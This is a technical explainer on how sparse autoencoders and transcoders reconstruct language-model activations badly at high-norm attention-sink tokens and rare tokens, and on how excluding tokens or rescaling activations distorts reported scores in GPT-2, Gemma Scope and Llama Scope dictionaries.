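# Reconstruction failures of sparse dictionaries on outlier and rare tokens

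## Sparse dictionaries, outlier tokens and reconstruction scores

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions for approximating each of a neural network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's internal numbers to work out what the network computes. A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes an activation vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates for each token at every layer. Researchers hope that the learned directions, called features, are meaningful to a human reader, since single coordinates rarely are.

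The approximation always leaves something over. If $x$ is the true activation and $\hat{x}$ the dictionary's reconstruction, then

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

with $e$ the error. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) starts from this split and then analyses $\hat{x}$ alone, on the ground that a well-trained dictionary captures the dominant structure. Whether that is safe depends on where $e$ is large. Researchers usually report the error as one average over tokens, and tokens are not alike. A few have vectors many times longer than the rest. Many vocabulary items hardly ever turn up in the training text, and chat models add markers that plain text doesn't contain at all. People who train and score dictionaries often leave some of these tokens out, at different steps and for different reasons, so two published error figures may not measure the same thing.

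### Autoencoders and transcoders

The most common sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reproduces the same activation that it reads. An encoder turns the activation into a code with one number per feature, almost all of them zero, and a decoder turns the code back into a vector. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use a version with a hard limit on the number of active features, the TopK SAE:

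$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}[W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-\mu-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}]\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + Dz$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation over the training data and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives one feature a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and zeroes the rest. Each column of $D$ is the unit-length direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. For GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, Delisle and Tan learn 3,072 features, allow 64 to be active at once, and train on five million tokens of Wikipedia text.

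Other SAEs reach sparsity by adding the sum of the code's entries to the loss (an L1 penalty) or by giving each feature a threshold below which it stays off (JumpReLU). Training then determines the average number of active features per token, written L0. People report L0 next to the error because more active features nearly always mean less error.

The loss in this recipe squares the error, so a token ten times farther from the mean than its neighbours can add a hundred times as much to the loss. The encoder's scores are inner products, so they scale with the vector's length as well as depending on its direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that only 13.4% of 64,450 live features in one dictionary met its criterion for encoding a direction. The rest mainly tracked the vector's length, which the paper attributes to the inner products. On a high-norm token (one whose vector is many times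 longer than the median), such features use up most of the sparse code. Delisle and Tan found a very similar pattern in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, where about 63 of the 64 active features on such tokens pointed at least partly along one dominant direction, leaving roughly one feature for whatever else the vector contains.

The other dictionary that needs a definition is the transcoder, and for that a little of the model's anatomy. A transformer, the architecture of almost all current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Two kinds of block take turns at reading a normalized copy of that vector and adding something to it. In an attention block a token collects information from itself and from earlier tokens. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each token separately. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP block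 and predicts what comes out:

$$\hat{y} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + D\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \text{minimizing } \mathbb{E}\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\|^2$$

where $\sigma$ is whatever sparse activation function the designer picks. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes transcoders of this sort under the name "Skip SAE", one through each MLP block of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features apiece and a billion training tokens. The recipe also rescales the input activations to a norm of $\sqrt{768}$. Applied token by token, a step like that removes the difference in length between tokens before training begins, which is one reason why preprocessing will matter as much as architecture in comparing dictionaries.

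An SAE shows what is present at one point in the network. A transcoder approximates a piece of the network's computation, so a researcher can replace each MLP block with a transcoder to get a replacement model. Signals between features are easier to trace in this model, but each transcoder's errors also affect the transcoders after it. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that reads and reconstructs several activations at once, for instance from two layers.

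### How a high-norm token arises

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A massive activation is a coordinate of the residual stream that is far larger than the others, in some cases by a factor of 100,000. Massive activations are very rare. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in two fixed coordinates and at two kinds of token: the starting token and the first period or newline. Their values hardly change with the input, and Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that the model relies on them as constant bias terms.

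Where do the constants come from? Work from 2026 gives a fairly complete chain for the first token. In a causal model a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the token at position zero attends only to itself. Every later token gets a weighted average of vectors that point in different directions, and averaging shortens them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, put this into a formula. Suppose each of the averaged vectors has length one and cosine $\alpha$ with a common axis, and the attention weights are $p_i$. The expected squared length of the average is

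$$\mathbb{E}\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]$$

At position zero the only attention weight is 1, so the squared length is also 1. If attention is spread evenly over ten tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, the squared length drops to 0.325. Measured differences are smaller but in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average length of the first attention block's output is 0.87 at position zero, 0.66 at position eight and 0.59 at position 64.

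That is only a modest difference, and an early MLP block turns it into a huge one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, took the block apart in Llama 2 7B. For the affected coordinates the MLP's output comes close to

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is one trigger direction that the affected coordinates nearly share, and $\lambda_k$ is very large. A token whose vector has no component along $s$ gets nothing. A token that lines up with $s$ gets an enormous value in all the affected coordinates together and in nearly fixed proportions. Because the first token's attention amounts to the same linear map in every prompt, it lands on $s$ again and again. The word itself scarcely matters: when Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item in turn at position zero,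 between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations, depending on the model. Periods and newlines get there by a side road, since in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so come to resemble a first token.

The massive activations persist through the middle blocks because each block adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, and the middle blocks add values two or three orders of magnitude smaller in these coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 writes the massive activations and block 62 cancels them by adding values of opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also traces them to one early layer, across several model families, and attributes them to the normalization and MLP weights together.

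Normalization does the rest. Each block reads the residual stream through

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

with $d$ the number of coordinates. Take a made-up vector with 4,096 coordinates, two of them at 1,000 and 500 and the others around 1. After normalization the two large ones are about 57 and 29, and the others have shrunk to about 0.06. For an ordinary token with all its coordinates around 1, nothing much changes. So the next block reads two coordinates and almost nothing else from the high-norm token, and since those two keep the same ratio everywhere, it reads practically the same vector in every prompt.

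An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token and divides its attention according to how well they match. The shares must sum to one, even when no earlier token holds anything useful. A key that never changes is a convenient default target for this attention, and in many heads the queries lie close to it. The token with that key becomes an attention sink, which draws much attention from later tokens regardless of its meaning. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that fit this account, in which attention concentrates on these tokens only in the layers after their massive activations have appeared.

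Watching only the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the dummy token that many tokenizers put before the text, isn't always enough, because another token can become the attention sink when BOS is absent. Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B and counted the heads that gave position zero more than 0.3 of their attention. From the third layer onward, the share was 95.4% both with and without BOS, so whichever token comes first becomes the sink. In Mistral-7B, removing BOS cut the share over all layers from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this drop to Mistral's sliding attention window, which moves past the first token during training. On their account, the model therefore never learned a sink for that position and depends on the BOS token's own embedding.

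The sinks also don't all sit at the front. Massive activations share a direction, and they are so large that this direction usually becomes the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most. Its share of the total variance therefore shows roughly how far outliers dominate a set of tokens. Delisle and Tan computed it with and without the first position, on texts of up to 128 tokens:

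| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position removes the problem for GPT-2 but doesn't help for Qwen. The third row shows that changing a tokenizer setting can make the same Llama model go from behaving like GPT-2 to behaving like Qwen. Skipping the first token can therefore work in one experiment and be useless in another on the same weights.

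High norm and attention sinks usually occur together, but not always. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different normalization. One variant, with an extra normalization at the end of each block, cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the measured sink rate (44.7% against 46.0%), and its predictions were slightly better. Another variant reduced the largest activation to 153 while the sink rate rose to 61%. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also qualifies the view that massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that each plays a separate role in limiting how much tokens mix. A norm filter, which drops activations above some multiple of the median norm, therefore finds high-norm tokens but may miss some sinks.

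### Why an error at a sink harms other tokens

When a dictionary reconstructs an ordinary token badly, most of the harm tends to stay near that token and in the later text that depends on it. Errors on a sink spread further because nearly every later token attends to it, in many heads and layers. An error in the sink's vector changes its key, which shifts attention from the sink to other tokens. Later tokens then take in a mixture of content that they would normally have ignored.

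The best-known demonstration doesn't involve a dictionary. To run models on long streams of text, engineers had tried keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that, with a window of 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose to 5,158 once the initial tokens had dropped out. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so a value this high means the model could barely predict the text. Putting a few initial tokens back restored normal performance, even though they were far from the text being predicted and had no bearing on its meaning.

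In a narrower edit, Delisle and Tan replaced only the PC1 component of each activation at a middle layer with its overall average. Next-token loss, in nats per prediction, rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The same edit along a random direction changed the loss by less than 0.01 in both models. They then replaced the component with its average at the same position in the text. This did no measurable harm in Llama, as one would expect if the first token's component is constant. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44 because its outliers also occur at other positions.

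The edit isn't a clean test of sinks, because it also shifts ordinary tokens toward an average skewed by the outliers. A better test removes the PC1 component earlier, from the output of the MLP block that writes it. In Llama-3.1-8B this raised the loss to 10.9, close to the 11.8 of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Restoring the component at the middle layer hardly helped, because the layers in between had already run without their sink. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma-2 models, however, the same operation on either of two early MLP blocks changed the loss by less than 0.02. How much damage to this direction affects the loss, and at which depth, therefore has to be measured for each model.

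### FVU, content FVU and splice cost

The usual reconstruction score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU): the squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean.

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

The score is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than predicting the mean, and it can exceed 1. Many papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 minus this score. Both expectations are taken over all tokens before dividing, so the score isn't the average of each token's own relative error. Tokens far from the mean dominate the denominator, and they can dominate the numerator too.

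Delisle and Tan therefore split the score. They remove the PC1 direction from both the error and the variance, and call what remains content FVU. Since PC1 is perpendicular to everything left over, squared lengths add up, and the total is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$$

where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance in the tokens under evaluation. If the dictionary gets PC1 nearly right, the first term vanishes and content FVU is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the total. With $w_1$ at 0.99 the factor is 100. The worst case among their own SAEs, on Qwen-2.5-7B, explains 99.96% of the variance and leaves a third of the content unexplained.

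Neither ratio measures how the error affects the model. To measure this, researchers splice $\hat{x}$ into the model in place of $x$ at one layer, run the remaining layers, and calculate how much the next-token loss rises.

$$\text{splice cost} = L(\hat{x}) - L(x)$$

Replacing activations with reconstructions from one of Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs adds 0.081 nats to a loss of 3.958, which raises perplexity by about 8%. Unlike FVU, this increase in loss includes the effect of errors at one token on predictions at other tokens, provided that the researcher replaced the sink's activation too.

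A small example shows how much a single token can affect a reconstruction score. In a hypothetical text of 128 tokens, 127 each have a squared deviation from the mean of 1, and the dictionary's squared error on each is 0.25. The remaining token is a sink with a squared deviation of 10,000. The mean is held fixed throughout.

If the dictionary reconstructs the sink well, with a squared error of 10, the total error is 127 × 0.25 + 10 = 41.75 and the total variance is 10,127, so FVU is about 0.4%. The dictionary would look excellent by this score, even though it misses a quarter of the variance in every token except the sink. Excluding the sink gives an FVU of 25%. A second dictionary, equally good on ordinary tokens but not trained on sinks, misses half of the sink's squared deviation. Its total error is 5,031.75, and its FVU is about 50%.

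| Dictionary | Squared error at the sink | FVU, all 128 tokens | FVU, sink left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sinks | 10 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Never trained on sinks | 5,000 | 50% | 25% |

The two dictionaries have the same value in the right-hand column, and content FVU may not separate them either. If the sink's deviation and error both lie along PC1, $w_1$ is 98.7% and content FVU is 25% in both rows. Only the PC1 term of the identity, 0.1% against 50%, then shows the second dictionary's error at the sink. If that error pointed in other directions, content FVU would rise sharply. Checking content FVU therefore guards against a misleadingly good total, but the PC1 term still needs to be checked.

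Text length also affects the score. If the example is lengthened to 2,048 tokens with one sink, the first dictionary's FVU rises from 0.4% to 4.3% with no change in quality. Delisle and Tan found the same effect in a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M, whose total FVU was 2.4% on 128-token chunks and 11.9% on 2,049-token chunks. When two published FVUs were measured at different context lengths, part of the difference between them reflects the share of tokens that were sinks.

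### Three places to leave a token out

According to Delisle and Tan, three large public collections of SAEs (Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope) exclude start, end and padding tokens. "Exclude" can refer to three separate choices here.

Exclusion from training means that the dictionary's training data contain no activations from these tokens. There are decent reasons to exclude them. High-norm tokens can supply nearly all of the loss, although they made up only 1.4% to 2.9% of the text in the three models where Delisle and Tan counted them, and a near-constant vector hardly needs a dictionary to explain it. But the encoder still returns a code for any vector it is given, and there is no reason to expect a sensible code for a vector hundreds of times longer than any in training. Excluding the tokens from training creates this failure but does not by itself hide it, since testing the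 dictionary on them will reveal it.

In exclusion from replacement, the researcher keeps the sink's original activation during splicing and substitutes reconstructions only at the other tokens. Later tokens then attend to an intact sink, so splice cost measures the dictionary's performance on ordinary tokens when the sink is correct. That may be exactly what the researcher wants to know, but this choice can also hide the most, because it leaves out the damage a badly reconstructed sink would do to all the other predictions. Someone who later runs the dictionary on every token, as in a replacement model, may get a far worse model than the published splice cost suggested.

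When a token is excluded from averaging, the dictionary still runs on it, but the reported score doesn't count it. For FVU, this removes both the token's error and its variance. In the example, FVU rises from 0.4% to 25% for one dictionary and falls from 50% to 25% for the other. A reader who knows only that sinks were left out of the average therefore can't tell whether the published FVU makes the dictionary look better or worse. Splice cost changes much less, because excluding the prediction at the sink removes only one of 128 loss terms, and any damage to the other 127 stays in the average.

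Excluding sinks from training, averaging or replacement is defensible on its own, but combining these choices causes trouble. If sinks are left out of training and averaging, the reported figure for the second dictionary in the table is a plausible-looking 25%. If they are also left out of replacement, the increase in loss from splicing in its reconstructions looks fine too. No published number then reflects what the dictionary does at the one token that every other token attends to.

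### Outlier tokens and rare tokens

A rare token is a vocabulary item that seldom occurs in the dictionary's training text. Its vector normally has an ordinary length. There are thousands of distinct rare tokens, and a given one may not appear in a million words. Outlier tokens, by contrast, are few in number, nearly identical to one another, and present in practically every prompt.

The training loss gives outlier tokens a large weight and rare tokens almost none. In the 128-token example, the sink accounts for 98.7% of the variance, so a low loss requires reconstructing it well. A token of ordinary norm that occurs once in a million accounts for about a millionth of the variance among ordinary tokens, and appears around five times in a training set of five million tokens. Devoting a feature to it barely lowers the average loss. For the same reason, failing to reconstruct it at all has almost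 no effect on total or content FVU. A norm filter won't catch it either, because its norm is ordinary. The failure still matters to anyone studying one of the few prompts that contain the token.

PC1 has little to do with rarity. When Delisle and Tan used PC1 alone to predict how frequent the current token was in the training text, they explained at most 1.4% of the variation in any of eight models. With the full activation they explained 92% to 95%, and removing PC1 from it barely lowered that figure. The information about a token's frequency in a model's activations is therefore almost entirely in the content part. In Pythia-1.4B, more common tokens tended to have larger PC1 components, with a rank correlation of about 0.54. The correlation was negative only among tokens in first position, at −0.62.

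The categories are connected in one case. In the vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the few tokens that did not produce massive activations at position zero were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings had barely changed from their initial values, probably because the model's training had rarely updated them.

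## OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries at the first position

OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 include the first position in training, replacement and scoring. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained them, along with TopK SAEs for a series of larger models up to GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In an appendix, they report that the first token of a text was very easy to reconstruct by the usual score, but gave clearly worse results than the other positions when they ran the model on the reconstructions.

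### Scaling every token to the same length

For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues chose layer 8 of 12, which is late enough to contain many features but not yet specialized for predicting the next token. All their texts were 64 tokens long, so first-position tokens made up about 1.6% of the data.

They rescaled each token's activation before encoding it. From every coordinate they subtracted $m$, the average of that vector's own coordinates, and then they divided by the length of what remained:

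$$u = \frac{x - m\mathbf{1}}{s}, \qquad s = \|x - m\mathbf{1}\|$$

The dictionary learns to reproduce $u$, which always has length one. The error score Gao and colleagues use, normalized MSE, is FVU computed on these same scaled vectors.

Their stated reason is that later blocks receive the residual stream through a normalization layer, so the scaled vector is closer to what those blocks use. Scaling also gives every token the same importance in training. Gao and colleagues believe that one of its main effects is to reduce the weight of first positions. If the first token's vector is 30 times as long as each of the other 63, it makes up 93% of the total squared length before scaling (900 of 963 units) and about 1.6% afterwards (1 of 64).

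### Easy to reconstruct, costly to replace

Tokens get harder to reconstruct later in a text. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because later tokens contain more features. That would fit a TopK dictionary, which can use only a fixed number of features per token and so leaves more out when a token contains more. Gao and colleagues trained and scored only on the first 64 positions, so their result doesn't directly show what happens in the much longer prompts that people usually study.

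The first position differs widely from this trend. Gao and colleagues call it "egregiously easy to reconstruct". Its vector hardly changes from one text to the next, so a dictionary that produced the same fixed vector at every first position would score very well there. The first token's vector is also more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except in GPT-2's early layers and its final layer.

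Gao and colleagues then measured splice cost and KL divergence, which is how far the predicted next-token probabilities move from the original ones. At the layers where the first position has a large norm, it did significantly worse than other positions on both measures, despite its lower normalized error. In the very early layers and the final layer, where its norm is closer to normal, its error and its effect on the loss were more typical.

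Normalized error also fails to track the damage from replacement across layers. The error grows with depth and then falls over the last two layers, while the damage keeps increasing to the end. At a single layer with sparsity held fixed, a larger dictionary reduces both along a clean power law. Normalized error is therefore a reasonable way to compare dictionaries of different sizes at one layer, but a poor guide to which positions or layers can be replaced safely.

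### Restoring the length

A dictionary trained on $u$ produces a vector of length around one, and the model needs a vector of the original length. To undo the scaling, one multiplies by $s$ and adds $m$ back:

$$\hat{x} = m\mathbf{1} + s\hat{u}, \qquad x - \hat{x} = s(u - \hat{u})$$

Gao and colleagues don't mention this step when they describe the replacement test, but the released code is strong evidence for it. In the usage example that OpenAI published with the GPT-2 dictionaries, the encoder returns the sparse code and a second object called "info", and the decoder takes both. The example then compares the decoder's output with the original, unscaled activation. If the output still had length one, the error would be nearly 100% for any long vector, so "info" almost certainly contains $m$ and $s$.

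The published results also make sense only if the length is restored. Later blocks add vectors of ordinary size to the residual stream, and these would swamp an activation of length one. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-feature dictionary, they equated the resulting loss with that of a model trained on 10% of GPT-4's compute. That is substantially worse than GPT-4, but a model running on activations of the wrong length would probably do far worse.

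The restored length is exact because it comes from the true activation and bypasses the sparse code. The splice therefore includes the first token's most unusual property, its enormous norm, but a researcher who looks only at the active features won't find it. Delisle and Tan count the two restored numbers as extra coefficients when they compare methods, which seems fairer than leaving them out.

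### Which predictions suffer

A low score can go with a large effect because, as the second half of the formula shows, the error in the restored vector is $s$ times the error in the scaled one. For an ordinary token of length 100, a squared relative error of 18%, close to the average for one of the released dictionaries, gives an error of length 42. A first token might have a length of about 3,000, made up of a constant component plus an ordinary part of length 100. If the dictionary reproduces only the constant component, the squared relative error is just 0.11%, but the error has length 100, more than twice the ordinary token's error, and contains everything that was particular to this first token.

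The next attention block, however, normalizes the vector before using it, which divides by 3,000 again, so absolute length alone doesn't determine how much the error matters. Later tokens get a version of the first token that is off by about 3%. That error can still add up across the 63 later tokens that attend to it.

The same error is much more serious for the first token's own prediction. The first position's norm is back near that of other positions at GPT-2's final layer, so the model has cancelled most of the large component by then, but it does not cancel the error. In the example, the ordinary part is gone, and no other token can restore it because the first position can attend only to itself. The model then has to predict the second token without information about the first.

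So the damage could fall on later predictions, on the prediction made at the first token, or on both. It is not entirely clear which Gao and colleagues measured. They report worse loss for "first token positions", and a caption refers to "first position token loss". The literal meaning is the loss on the prediction made at the first position, but the phrases could also mean the loss over the whole text caused by replacing that position.

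They hypothesize that the large component matters for the loss on other tokens but not on the current one. They suggest that it is mainly used by later tokens through attention, and that the model may subtract it at the final layer, when predicting the next word. If the measured loss is for the prediction made at the first token, this explains the mismatch, because normalized error mostly reflects a component that isn't needed for that prediction.

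Gao and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison across layers, where the mismatch appears and disappears along with the large norm. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the cause, because early and final layers differ from middle ones in many other ways. A direct test would replace only the first position, then score the prediction at that position separately from all later predictions. Gao and colleagues present their account as consistent with the results and don't report such a test.

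The PC1 edit by Delisle and Tan comes closer, since GPT-2's PC1 mainly reflects the first position. Replacing the component with its overall average raised GPT-2's mean loss from 3.93 to 4.73. In texts of dozens of tokens, the first prediction alone could hardly raise the mean by 0.8, so other predictions must have worsened too. Part of that may be because the edit also shifts ordinary tokens. The hypothesis also has to fit the earlier result that removing the same direction from either of two early MLP blocks hardly affected GPT-2, perhaps because other blocks write it too.

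Setting the component to its average at the same position is more informative here, and it raised the loss by only 0.004. Predictions at later tokens apparently depend on the large component being present, but a constant value is enough, and a dictionary can easily learn a constant. Gao and colleagues found a feature for it in their layer-8 GPT-2 dictionaries, with a value usually between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token. This makes it more likely that the damage they saw fell mainly on the first token's own prediction, but that is an inference, since neither experiment separates this loss from the loss on later predictions.

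### Content error on scaled and unscaled activations

Delisle and Tan also scored two of OpenAI's released dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, each with 32 active features per token. On scaled activations, the dictionary with about 32,000 features had a total FVU of 17.7% and a content FVU of 18.2%, and the one with about 128,000 features had a total FVU of 14.6% and a content FVU of 15.1%. Content FVU was 1.03 times total FVU in both cases. In the original activation space, the ratio for one of these dictionaries was 10.9.

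The change comes entirely from how much each token counts. If the error along PC1 is negligible, a ratio of 10.9 means that PC1 accounts for about 91% of the variance, and a ratio of 1.03 means that it accounts for about 3%. On scaled activations, a good total score can no longer come mainly from reconstructing the first position. An FVU of 17.7% sounds much worse than the 0.4% that Delisle and Tan's own GPT-2 dictionaries reach on unscaled activations, but it is far more informative about ordinary tokens. The content FVU of those dictionaries is 13.7%, so the two sets are not far apart. (They differ in layer, number of features and sparsity, so this isn't a ranking.)

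Scaling therefore corrects the headline score. It could also improve the dictionary, because training no longer concentrates on a few very large vectors. To test this, Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries with and without the two-step scaling, each with 64 active features. They restored the original mean and length before scoring, and averaged the results over three training runs. The loss columns below give the model's next-token loss when it runs on the reconstructions.

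| Model | Content FVU, unscaled training | Content FVU, scaled training | Loss, unscaled training | Loss, scaled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.8% | 4.114 | 4.129 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 22.2% | 3.196 | 3.201 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.042 | 3.038 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 47.4% | 2.505 | 2.656 |

Scaling made almost no difference to reconstruction in three of the models, but it made Qwen's dictionary considerably worse. (Dropping high-norm tokens from training does much more damage, at least when the dictionary later has to run on those tokens.) For GPT-2, total FVU was still 0.4% after the original lengths were restored, about 1/31 of content FVU. Training on scaled activations and then reporting FVU on restored ones therefore still gives a misleading total.

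The Qwen result probably occurs because scaling reduces the weight of a sink's ordinary content along with that of its large component. In unscaled training, an error of length 50 adds the same amount to the loss wherever it occurs. After scaling, an error of length 50 on a vector of length 3,000 counts 1/900 as much as it does on a vector of length 100. The loss therefore barely penalizes the dictionary for failing to reconstruct what distinguishes one sink from another, and restoring the original length enlarges the error again. Qwen has sinks at many positions besides the first, so more of this content can be lost.

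The same mechanism fits the first-position result in GPT-2, where each text has one main sink and its effect is barely visible in the average. The scaled GPT-2 dictionaries in the table raise the model's loss by 0.015 nats more than the unscaled ones do. The evaluation texts averaged about 72 tokens, so if that increase came entirely from the first prediction, the loss on that prediction would be about one nat higher. We can't tell from Delisle and Tan's averages whether this happened.

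Even with scaling, the sink's direction still appears in the code for ordinary tokens. The first-position feature that Gao and colleagues found was active on about 30% of tokens, although only one token in 64 is a first token. Nearly all of its activations were therefore at later positions, where they were small and looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these activations are interference, caused by ordinary vectors that point slightly along the first-position direction. There was also always a second feature pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. They suspect that it cancels the spurious activations and reflects a failure of optimization. When both features are active on an ordinary token, they take up two of its few active features and contribute almost nothing to its reconstruction.

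## Gemma Scope and the masking of special tokens

OpenAI kept the first position in its data and scaled its activation down to the same length as every other token's. Google DeepMind instead left it out for its widely used Gemma Scope dictionaries by masking start, end and padding tokens. Masking skips these tokens based on their identity, whatever their activations look like.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the first release, which covers every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the smaller two models has separate JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) does the same for five Gemma 3 models and adds transcoders and crosscoders.

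### Which exclusions the reports describe

Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens from the activations they collected for training. They give no reason at that point, but one possible reason is that start tokens could have dominated the loss, because they divide all activations from a given site by the same fixed number, which preserves differences in norm between tokens. When they later trained SAEs on a chat model, they skipped the fixed opening of the user's turn because those tokens have a much larger norm and are identical in every document, which is also true of the start token.

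McDougall and colleagues don't mention special tokens when describing the training data. But they say they discuss training choices in detail only where these differ from the first release, so the exclusion presumably carries over. Delisle and Tan also list Gemma Scope 2 among the collections that exclude these tokens.

Both teams scored their dictionaries on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked special tokens "when aggregating the results" for FVU, L0 and the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions. They used the same mask when they counted how often each feature fires.

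Both teams measured how much the loss rises when a dictionary is spliced into the model, but neither says whether the start token's activation was replaced along with the rest. The phrase "when aggregating" suggests that the mask was applied after the run. If so, the reconstructed start token went into the model, and only the prediction made at that token was left out of the average. But a team that kept the original activation at the start token could have used the same wording.

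| Release | Training | Replacement | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Start, end and padding excluded | Not stated | Start, end and padding excluded |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Presumably the same | Not stated | Start, end and padding excluded |
| Llama Scope | Start and end excluded | Not stated | No exclusion mentioned |

The missing detail matters far more than the stated one, because the mask drops only about a thousandth of the predictions, while a bad start token could damage all the others.

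Lieberum and colleagues also measured how much the model's loss rose at each position when SAE reconstructions were spliced in. The results were noisy, but the increase seemed slightly smaller for the first few tokens, particularly with residual-stream SAEs. A badly reconstructed start token would be expected to harm early predictions at least as much as later ones, since early tokens have little else to attend to. Given the noise, this is weak evidence that either the start token's original activation was left in place or the SAEs reconstructed it tolerably well despite never having trained on it.

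The same gap makes it unclear what some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries learned about the start token. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few dictionaries "end to end" by running the model on reconstructions and adjusting each dictionary to reduce squared error and bring the model's predictions closer to the original ones. If they replaced the start token's activation too, this stage would have trained the dictionary on that token indirectly, through its effect on later predictions. If they left the original activation in place, the dictionary never learned anything about the token. The published description is compatible with both possibilities.

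Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, is harder still to compare. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, put a start token before every document and excluded start and end tokens from training. They evaluated on 50 million tokens of held-out text and mention no mask. They also define explained variance without subtracting the mean:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

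Averaged over tokens, the denominator is larger than the variance by the squared length of the mean activation:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2 + \|\bar{x}\|^2$$

If the score here divides the average error by the average squared length, a dictionary that always returned the mean would score above zero, even though it would explain none of the variance. If start tokens were included, their long vectors would also weigh heavily in both averages. One minus this score is therefore not the FVU that the Gemma Scope teams report, and would not be even if the models were the same.

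### Error by position with special tokens masked

Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction loss against position for SAEs with about 131,000 features at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. With the start token masked, the loss still began close to zero and climbed rapidly over the first few tokens. After that, the three sites diverged:

- For attention SAEs, the loss kept rising but was essentially flat after 100 tokens.
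- For residual-stream SAEs, it also kept rising and levelled off more gradually.
- For MLP SAEs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.

Other layers, model sizes and sparsity levels gave similar curves.

Gemma Scope speculates that attention does most of its processing when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, so its output keeps getting richer as the text grows. On this account, MLP layers do more local processing, such as recognizing short runs of words, which needs only a few tokens of context. The explanation fits the difference between the attention and MLP curves quite well, but it doesn't explain why the MLP loss falls slightly after the tenth token.

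The very low start may have a simpler cause. The first token of the text can attend only to itself and the start token. Since the start token never varies, the activation at that position depends only on the first token, which leaves much less to reconstruct than at a position with hundreds of tokens before it.

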